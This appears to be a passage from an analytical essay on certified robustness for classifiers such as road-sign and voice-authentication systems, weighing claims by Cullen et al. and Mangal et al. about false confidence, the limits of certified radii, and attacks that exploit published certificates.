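At a login, an attacker would aim to reach a weaker check. A thief who knows the answers to a customer's security questions but cannot imitate their voice could play a noisy recording and wait for the bank to ask the questions instead. Failing the voice check in the ordinary way would usually lead to the same questions, so this weakness exists even without certification. But certification sends more honest customers to the questions, which makes a thief harder to spot among them.

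### The dispute over false confidence

Cullen et al. and Mangal et al. agree that no attack within the certified radius can have changed a certified answer, but they disagree about how useful this guarantee is when the defender cannot know how much the input was changed.

A certificate rules out every successful attack up to its radius, so Cullen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it provides no information about whether someone has attacked an input. Mangal and colleagues also cite a study in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were robust, so a certificate is some evidence of a correct answer when nobody is attacking. The Shadow Attack shows that a certificate can stop being evidence of a correct answer when someone is attacking.

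Cullen and colleagues also argue that the only reliable, actionable information is the absence of a certificate. For road signs, even a missing certificate is very weak evidence of tampering. Suppose one sign in 10,000 has been altered, no altered sign can be certified, and 40% of intact signs also lack a certificate. Then only about one in 4,000 uncertified signs has been altered.

Mangal and colleagues argue that certification offers a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. This holds only for attacks within the certified radius r, and r has a limit, because two inputs with different correct answers can both be certified at r only if they are at least 2r apart. Suppose a 30 sign and an 80 sign differ in 15 pixels, by 0.8 in each colour. They are then about 5.4 apart, so no classifier can read both correctly and certify both beyond a radius of about 2.7. Better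 training could not extend both certificates to cover the sticker in the earlier example, which changes the image by 4.33. Certificates for patches avoid this limit by restricting where the change can be instead of its total size.

Certificates can also help attackers. An attacker who knows that the certified radius is 0.5 can skip smaller changes and start searching there. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) describes an attack that uses this information. It found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was over 10% smaller. The advantage is real but modest, and the attacker still has to go beyond the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues sensibly recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, though this won't stop an attacker who has a copy of the model and can compute the certificates.

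The claim that certificates create false confidence has the least evidence. Cullen and colleagues fear that a company which believes its model is guaranteed to be robust will neglect other protections. They draw an analogy to privacy software, where companies can advertise formal guarantees, but they present no study of how engineers or buyers understand robustness certificates. There is also no known case in sign recognition or user authentication, since no product appears to advertise such a certificate.

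The word "certified" can mislead, particularly for cars, because manufacturers and authorities already use "certificate" for an official document stating that a company meets the rules. Someone who reads that a sign classifier is "certified" could easily assume that an authority has tested it against stickers, when the proof may cover only changes too faint to see.
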